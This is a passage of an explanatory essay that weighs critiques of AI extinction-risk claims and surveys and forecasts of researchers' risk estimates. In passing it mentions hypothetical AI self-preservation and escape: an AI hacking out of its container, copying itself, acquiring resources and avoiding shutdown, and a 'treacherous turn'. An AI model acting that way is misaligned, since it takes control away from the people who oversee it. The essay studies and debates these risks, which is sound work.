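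The first is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. Alexander cites a survey of mostly academic researchers, along with Bengio and Hinton, though Hinton is an awkward example because he worked at Google until 2023. Other people risked or gave up large sums to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

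These people belong in the bottom row of the table, though losing a fortune only proves that someone believes a claim. AI companies employ thousands of people, and the few who leave in protest get the press coverage. O'Sullivan also responds to the point about academics, saying that donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, have paid for much of the research on AI safety, and that this funding shapes what researchers study. That is a reason to be careful with the conclusions of safety institutes, but it doesn't explain why researchers who don't work on safety are worried too.

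Alexander's second reason is that company leaders were worried before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in the technology industry, he was already debating with Yudkowsky how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. Turing and Good had raised the worry decades before any of these companies existed, so the companies can't have invented it to sell chatbots. But that doesn't show whether they use it that way now. People who expect AI to be immensely powerful are more likely than others to fear it and more likely to start a company to build it.

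His third reason is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Swoboda and colleagues agree that frightening politicians about your own product is a risky way to avoid regulation. A company that only wanted to look powerful could talk about curing cancer. On the other hand, Anthropic's shares jumped on the day it announced its training delay, so caution doesn't always frighten investors. (One day's trading is thin evidence either way.)

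Alexander makes a strong case that there is no conspiracy, but it doesn't weaken Serazio's claim, because an honest warning can be good for business without anyone planning it.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports more specific charges from the organisers, including that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

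Many of the people who signed this think the danger is real, even though it sounds like the hype objection. They include Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped devise the off-switch game. Steven Pinker, who finds most doom scenarios preposterous, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

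People who disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous can sign the same statement against Anthropic, because whether the company deserves its reputation is a separate question. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can accuse it of selling a fantasy, while someone who thinks the danger is real can accuse it of making things worse. A long list of famous signers doesn't prove the charges. Anthropic's decision twelve days later to delay a training run is some evidence that its concern for safety isn't only branding, though a company that cared only about its image might have done the same.

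### Science fiction and religion

The tech critic Marx (2026) says in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that a superintelligence that turns on its creators sounds like the plot of a blockbuster film. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute warned against "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science". Cegłowski also called the computer that takes over the world a stock device of science fiction and compared belief in superintelligence to a religion. O'Sullivan says the early writing on the subject by Yudkowsky and others is like medieval theology, brilliant and intricate but cut off from how people build AI. He grants that it clarified questions about control that later proved useful.

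Whether something has appeared in fiction tells us very little about whether it will happen. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, thirty-one years before anyone exploded one, but he also wrote about a time machine. The resemblance between AI risk scenarios and science fiction is still a reason for care, because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. Butterick (2026), a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, complains in *Big AI to humanity* that scenarios like those in the *Terminator* films give people something to fear without suggesting any realistic policy. But he accepts that an AI could plausibly hack its way out of its container, and says this is already happening.

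Cegłowski's own talk opens with an example of a better way to treat a frightening idea. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself, rather than discussing where the fear had come from, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could do this because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can do the same calculation for superintelligence, which may be why so much of the debate is about the people involved.

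The comparison with religion would be a serious objection if it meant that nothing could change the believers' minds. That may be true of some of them, but Carlsmith revised his estimate of the risk within a year, and Yudkowsky once believed the opposite of what he believes now.

### Does the worry crowd out present harms?

O'Sullivan wants people to think about Amazon warehouse workers, whose handheld devices time their movements, and about the moderators who look at images of child abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to filter them. He says their suffering is real, while superintelligence is still theoretical. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru considers talk of existential risk a diversion by the same people who fund AI companies. In a 2023 editorial, part of which the AI Now Institute republished, the journal *Nature* complained that "doomsday talk" encourages countries to race for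 AI, which helps technology companies, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has the four effects in the table below. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI does today.

| Claimed effect | Swoboda and colleagues' verdict |
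|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry |
| Executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | They are prominent because they are rich and powerful, as in other industries, and many other people take part |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence of this. Google, for example, publicly apologised for biased images and took its image generator offline |
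| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk |

They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one risk needn't reduce attention to another. They accept that there may be some distraction. For example, a laboratory that spends a month removing biased material from its training data can't spend that month studying deception. But they find the argument's claims largely unsupported.

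One of these researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk. That is a reason to check their examples, most of which come from 2024, but not to dismiss their reasoning. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as proof that politicians care about present harms, because it covers bias, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that the order mentions such harms but that its most forceful obligations apply to very large models and future systems.

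O'Sullivan's reading is more careful here, since a mention in an order does little for a warehouse worker. But he would also have to show that warehouse workers would have got more protection if nobody had worried about superintelligence, and governments had neglected those workers long before they had heard of the idea.

The two causes also need many of the same laws. O'Sullivan suggests that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Many people who fear extinction ask for the same measures. Price recommends that the two groups work together, because anyone regulating AI has to deal with both kinds of risk.

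### What doomsday headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of the distraction argument in 2024, with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants in total. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

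The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of present harms | Change in the first test | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
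| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction. It just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. Of the six changes, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant after that correction. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

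This is good evidence that people can worry about more than one thing at a time, but much weaker evidence about politics. A participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, whereas a minister with £100 million to spend on AI has to divide it between them. Reading five headlines once is also very different from being lobbied for years, and legislators may respond more to donors and advisers than to headlines. Researchers would have to study budgets and laws to learn whether the worry diverts money from work on present harms.

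Warnings of extinction may not distract the public much from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings haven't produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, even campaigners who care only about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

### Are people the real danger?

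Some critics accept that AI could be catastrophic but think the danger comes from human weakness rather than superintelligence. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, for example, blames "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". An AI with no goals of its own could still cause a disaster if it was unreliable and a careless official let it run a power grid, or if a terrorist used it to make a weapon. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument from human frailty as follows.

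1. AI poses an existential risk only because of human frailty, such as recklessness, ignorance or malice.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So they can reduce it that way.
4. They have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues find premise 4 plausible but doubt that premise 1 covers every case. Several research groups might each act sensibly and publish results that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. A defender can answer that failing to foresee the danger was itself a frailty. But if every mistake counts as frailty, premise 1 is true by definition and gives no practical guidance.

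Premise 2 assumes that people can overcome their weaknesses well enough and soon enough, though with a superintelligence they might get only one chance. Premise 5 is the least convincing, because someone has to study how a takeover could happen to know which human errors matter most. For example, an engineer who has never heard of a treacherous turn may not think it reckless to trust an AI that has passed a thousand tests.

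Swoboda and colleagues also point out that Hinton and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. If leading experts can make an error that large, relying on better human judgement is risky.

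## How have researchers and forecasters judged the arguments?

Hinton and LeCun are only two people, so their disagreement is a poor guide to what informed people think in general. Researchers have surveyed AI specialists, tested arguments on the public, and had worried experts debate sceptical forecasters for weeks. Their figures for the chance of catastrophe range from about one in a thousand to one in two, depending on whom they asked and how they put the question.

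### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys. Katja Grace, who doubts that useful AI would be a maximiser, led those in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*.

For the latest survey, Grace's team questioned 1,580 researchers in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The researchers had presented papers at big AI conferences, and most were academics. Alexander reports that over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". People often shorten this to "extinction", but a researcher who expected AI to take charge permanently without killing anyone would count too. Alexander also reports that 72 percent wanted AI safety research given higher priority.

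Small differences in how a survey question is asked can change the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which different groups saw different versions.

| What researchers estimated the chance of | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
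| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the bottom row should not be higher than the top one. Each version went to different people, so no one contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. The share of researchers who gave at least 10 percent also varied between versions, from 38 to 51 percent, so the "over half" from 2024 is weak evidence that researchers had become more worried.

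The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The mean estimate was 16 percent and the median was 5 percent, so someone can accurately cite the first to frighten people or the second to calm them.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates in the same survey. Researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

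Another weakness is that only about 15 percent of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. If half of those gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 percent, though neither extreme is plausible. Grace and colleagues checked for bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But they could compare people only by facts they had about everyone, and they couldn't know how worried the non-respondents were.

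Critics also object to how the surveys are funded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, and that some researchers suspect this influenced the questions about extinction. One participant regretted taking part. The suspicion is reasonable, but anyone can read the questions and judge whether they are slanted. The real problem is that respondents have to give a number even if they have never thought about the subject.

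A team at University College London avoided this by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries the open question of what worried them most about AI (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3 percent mentioned existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

This result and the AI Impacts result can both be right, though they seem to conflict. A motorist may accept a 1 percent chance of someday dying in a crash and still say the worst thing about driving is the price of petrol. An open-ended question is a good way to learn what researchers think about most, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who mentions misinformation first might give extinction a 10 percent chance or none at all.

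*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't show that they believe any of the five premises either, since someone could favour it because of job losses or cyberattacks.

Who is surveyed can affect the results even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a lightly edited version of the AI Impacts question before an event on existential risk. Their mean estimate was 50.5 percent, three times that of the AI researchers. They had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference, though AI had also advanced a lot in the two years between the surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016),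 in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three, but this survey had a similar problem, since two of the groups came from conferences on general AI and the philosophy of AI.

### Do AI experts know the arguments?

A researcher can publish excellent work on image recognition without having read about superintelligence. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) therefore asked 111 AI experts which safety concepts they knew and what they thought of the risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind premise 4, but 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

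Field found that experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried.

Field's result could mean that reading the arguments makes people worry, but it could also arise because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read them. Similarly, most philosophers of religion believe in God, unlike most other philosophers, but few atheists accept that they have simply missed the arguments. Field's result does show that a typical AI researcher's low estimate rarely reflects a judgement of Bostrom's case, because most AI researchers have never encountered a central part of it.

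Interviews let people explain their views, but the samples are much smaller. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. That could be because company researchers see unreleased models, or because people who expect explosive growth go to work where they think it will happen. The most common fears were that a few people would gain too much power and that AI would advance rapidly in secret, neither of which requires an AI to have desires.

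### Which arguments change people's minds?

To test whether reading an argument makes people more worried, researchers have to show it to people who didn't choose to read it. Grace and Nathan Young did this with members of the American public. They had already compiled AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which sets out each argument with some counterarguments. The first argument is close to the five premises.

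AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll on AI risk that Grace and Young ran four times. It calls the poll "small and scrappy" and the results very confusing. When participants read an argument together with its counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimate of the risk than raised it. When they read only the argument, estimates rose by 1.3 percent on average, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. The estimates also depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons.

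A reader of the AI Impacts blog found it embarrassing that counterarguments could reverse the effect so dramatically, and suggested adding a reply to each one, which might reverse the effect again. People may have been reacting to the fact that an objection existed rather than to what it said. The poll is too rough to rank the ten arguments, and a bad argument can still persuade people. But an estimate is probably not a settled belief if swapping a slider for a text box can change it.

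### Two months of debate

The most thorough attempt to resolve the disagreement was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. In a large forecasting tournament the institute had held the year before, specialists in AI and other dangers had been far more pessimistic than "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars, and the institute wanted to know why.

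For a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The participants read and discussed each other's arguments, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 percent. By the end, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent, still a more than 160-fold difference.

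The journalist Dylan Matthews, in an article reposted by Ethical Psychology, concludes that a lack of information can't explain the gap between the two sides, because weeks of new information and opposing views would have narrowed it more. The two sides also didn't disagree much about the next few years. One of the best tests they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

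The two groups disagreed mostly about the more distant future and about which side had the burden of proof. The sceptics thought that human extinction would be very hard to bring about, that the world usually changes slowly, and that anyone predicting otherwise needs very strong evidence. The worried participants thought that creating something much more intelligent than people was dangerous by default, so those who called it safe had to show that it was. Andreessen's demand for proof and Bostrom's cave example reflect the same disagreement.

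The groups' forecasts were much closer for a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Many of the sceptics, then, mainly doubted that things would go so badly wrong this century, and were not confident that people would keep AI under control forever.

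Twenty-two people are a small sample, and the institute picked them because they disagreed. Each side also has a weakness as a judge. People who specialise in existential risk often do so because they were already worried, while superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known within months or a few years. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

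### Newer forecasts

The institute's more recent work is a regular survey of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than AI company leaders were predicting. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave 30 percent or less. AI solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in 2026. One surprise doesn't prove the experts wrong, but it is a reason to suspect that their other forecasts are too slow.

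The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports an expert panel's forecasts, made between 19 May and 10 June 2026, of catastrophes in which AI kills more than a tenth of all people within five years. It gives the median expert's estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which AI can match or beat the best people at mental and physical tasks.

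| Catastrophe happens by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These estimates include catastrophes short of extinction, such as a pandemic that killed a billion people, if AI directly caused it, but they exclude a bloodless takeover. The experts attributed about two-thirds of this century's risk of such a catastrophe to AI in the rapid world, and about 30 percent in the slow one. A person's view of premise 2 can therefore greatly affect how dangerous they think AI is, even if their view of what an AI would want stays the same.

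Superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about a smaller disaster, in which AI killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. They put the probability at 70 percent, compared with 62 percent for the experts and 35 percent for the public. The panel disagreed about what would happen next, and some forecasters expected disasters of that size to frighten governments into acting before a much worse one could happen.

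### Are the numbers just moods?

Pinker argues that all such figures are moods expressed as decimals. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at one in five in one essay and one in three in another. He adds that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination, going by a betting market's odds for Rubio. Unlike a bet that everyone will die, which nobody could collect on, a bet on Rubio will win or lose money in 2028, and that gives bettors a reason to be careful.

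In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 percent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a number sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. The numbers are also hard to compare. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include less final disasters. Two estimates that Klainerman (2026) cites in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* can't be meaningfully averaged, because one researcher's 50 percent came with no time limit, while another's reported 70 percent was for the next three years and assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

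More data might not fix this. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that we lack even a clear framework for thinking about how self-improving AI would turn out. An insurer with no records for a new model of car does have such a framework, because it still knows roughly how cars crash.

Normally, we can test forecasters by checking how often they are right. For example, it should rain on about one in ten of the days to which a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain. We can't test forecasts of human extinction this way, and even survival would be only weak evidence about which forecasters to trust. In the 2023 debate, the sceptics thought humanity was 99.88 percent likely to reach 2100 safely, and the worried group thought it was 80 percent likely. If you trusted the two groups equally and humanity did reach 2100 safely, your trust in the sceptics should rise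 only from 50 percent to about 56 percent.

Pinker is right that nobody has measured these probabilities. But people still have to decide what to do, and doing nothing about a danger makes sense only if it is unlikely or if nothing would help. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to worry more about climate change, but he agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says he joined because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, and because the stakes are so high that he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the risk.

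A very rough estimate is often enough to make a decision. Suppose, for simplicity, that a government values each of the world's 8.3 billion lives at $1 million and is considering two precautions.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth paying for if the risk of extinction is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research programme | $10 billion | A tenth | 0.0012% |
| A long worldwide halt to AI development | $100 trillion | Half | 2.4% |

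Both sides of the 2023 debate should support the research programme, since even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent is a hundred times the threshold, but they would disagree about the halt. Whether the true figure is 1 percent or 20 percent therefore hardly matters for cheap precautions but matters a great deal for drastic ones, where a general feeling about the risk is least adequate as a basis for decisions.

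A weakness of this defence is that the share of the risk a precaution removes is also a guess. If the research programme achieved nothing, it would waste money however great the danger. With a threshold as low as 0.0012 percent, almost any frightening scenario would qualify for funding. Showing that this danger deserves the money more than the others do would still require arguments rather than a survey.

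### What can expert opinion add?

Expert opinions deserve more weight on some of the five premises than on others. Whether training reliably produces the goals that engineers intend is partly a question about how real systems behave, and the people who train those systems know things that outsiders don't. They have less of an advantage in judging whether a superintelligence could gain power over people, because specialists in machine learning have no particular training in economics, war or persuasion, and nobody has any experience of superintelligence.

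Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence when they all rely on the same argument. Ten colleagues who tell you that a restaurant has closed give you ten pieces of evidence if each of them walked past it, but only one if they all read the same message. Similarly, if researchers worry because they found Bostrom convincing, a reader who has found a mistake in his reasoning needn't be swayed by their number, but should wonder why so many clever people missed it.

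Field's numbers suggest that much of the concern doesn't come directly from Bostrom. Seventy-eight percent of the experts thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, so at least 57 percent supported concern without having heard of it. That makes their opinion more independent of his argument, but also less relevant to it, because "catastrophic risks" include terrorism and accidents as well as a takeover.

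Surveys can refute claims about what experts believe. Around half of the researchers surveyed give at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, so it isn't only a fringe that takes the danger seriously. The median estimate is 5 or 10 percent, far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty, so most of them don't agree with him either. Surveys are much weaker evidence that any particular number is correct, because experts may be relying on each other's opinions. One of AI Impacts' ten arguments for existential risk is that experts believe in it. A researcher who reads that half the field gives at least a 10 percent chance of disaster may well answer "10 percent" in the next survey without having learned anything new about AI.
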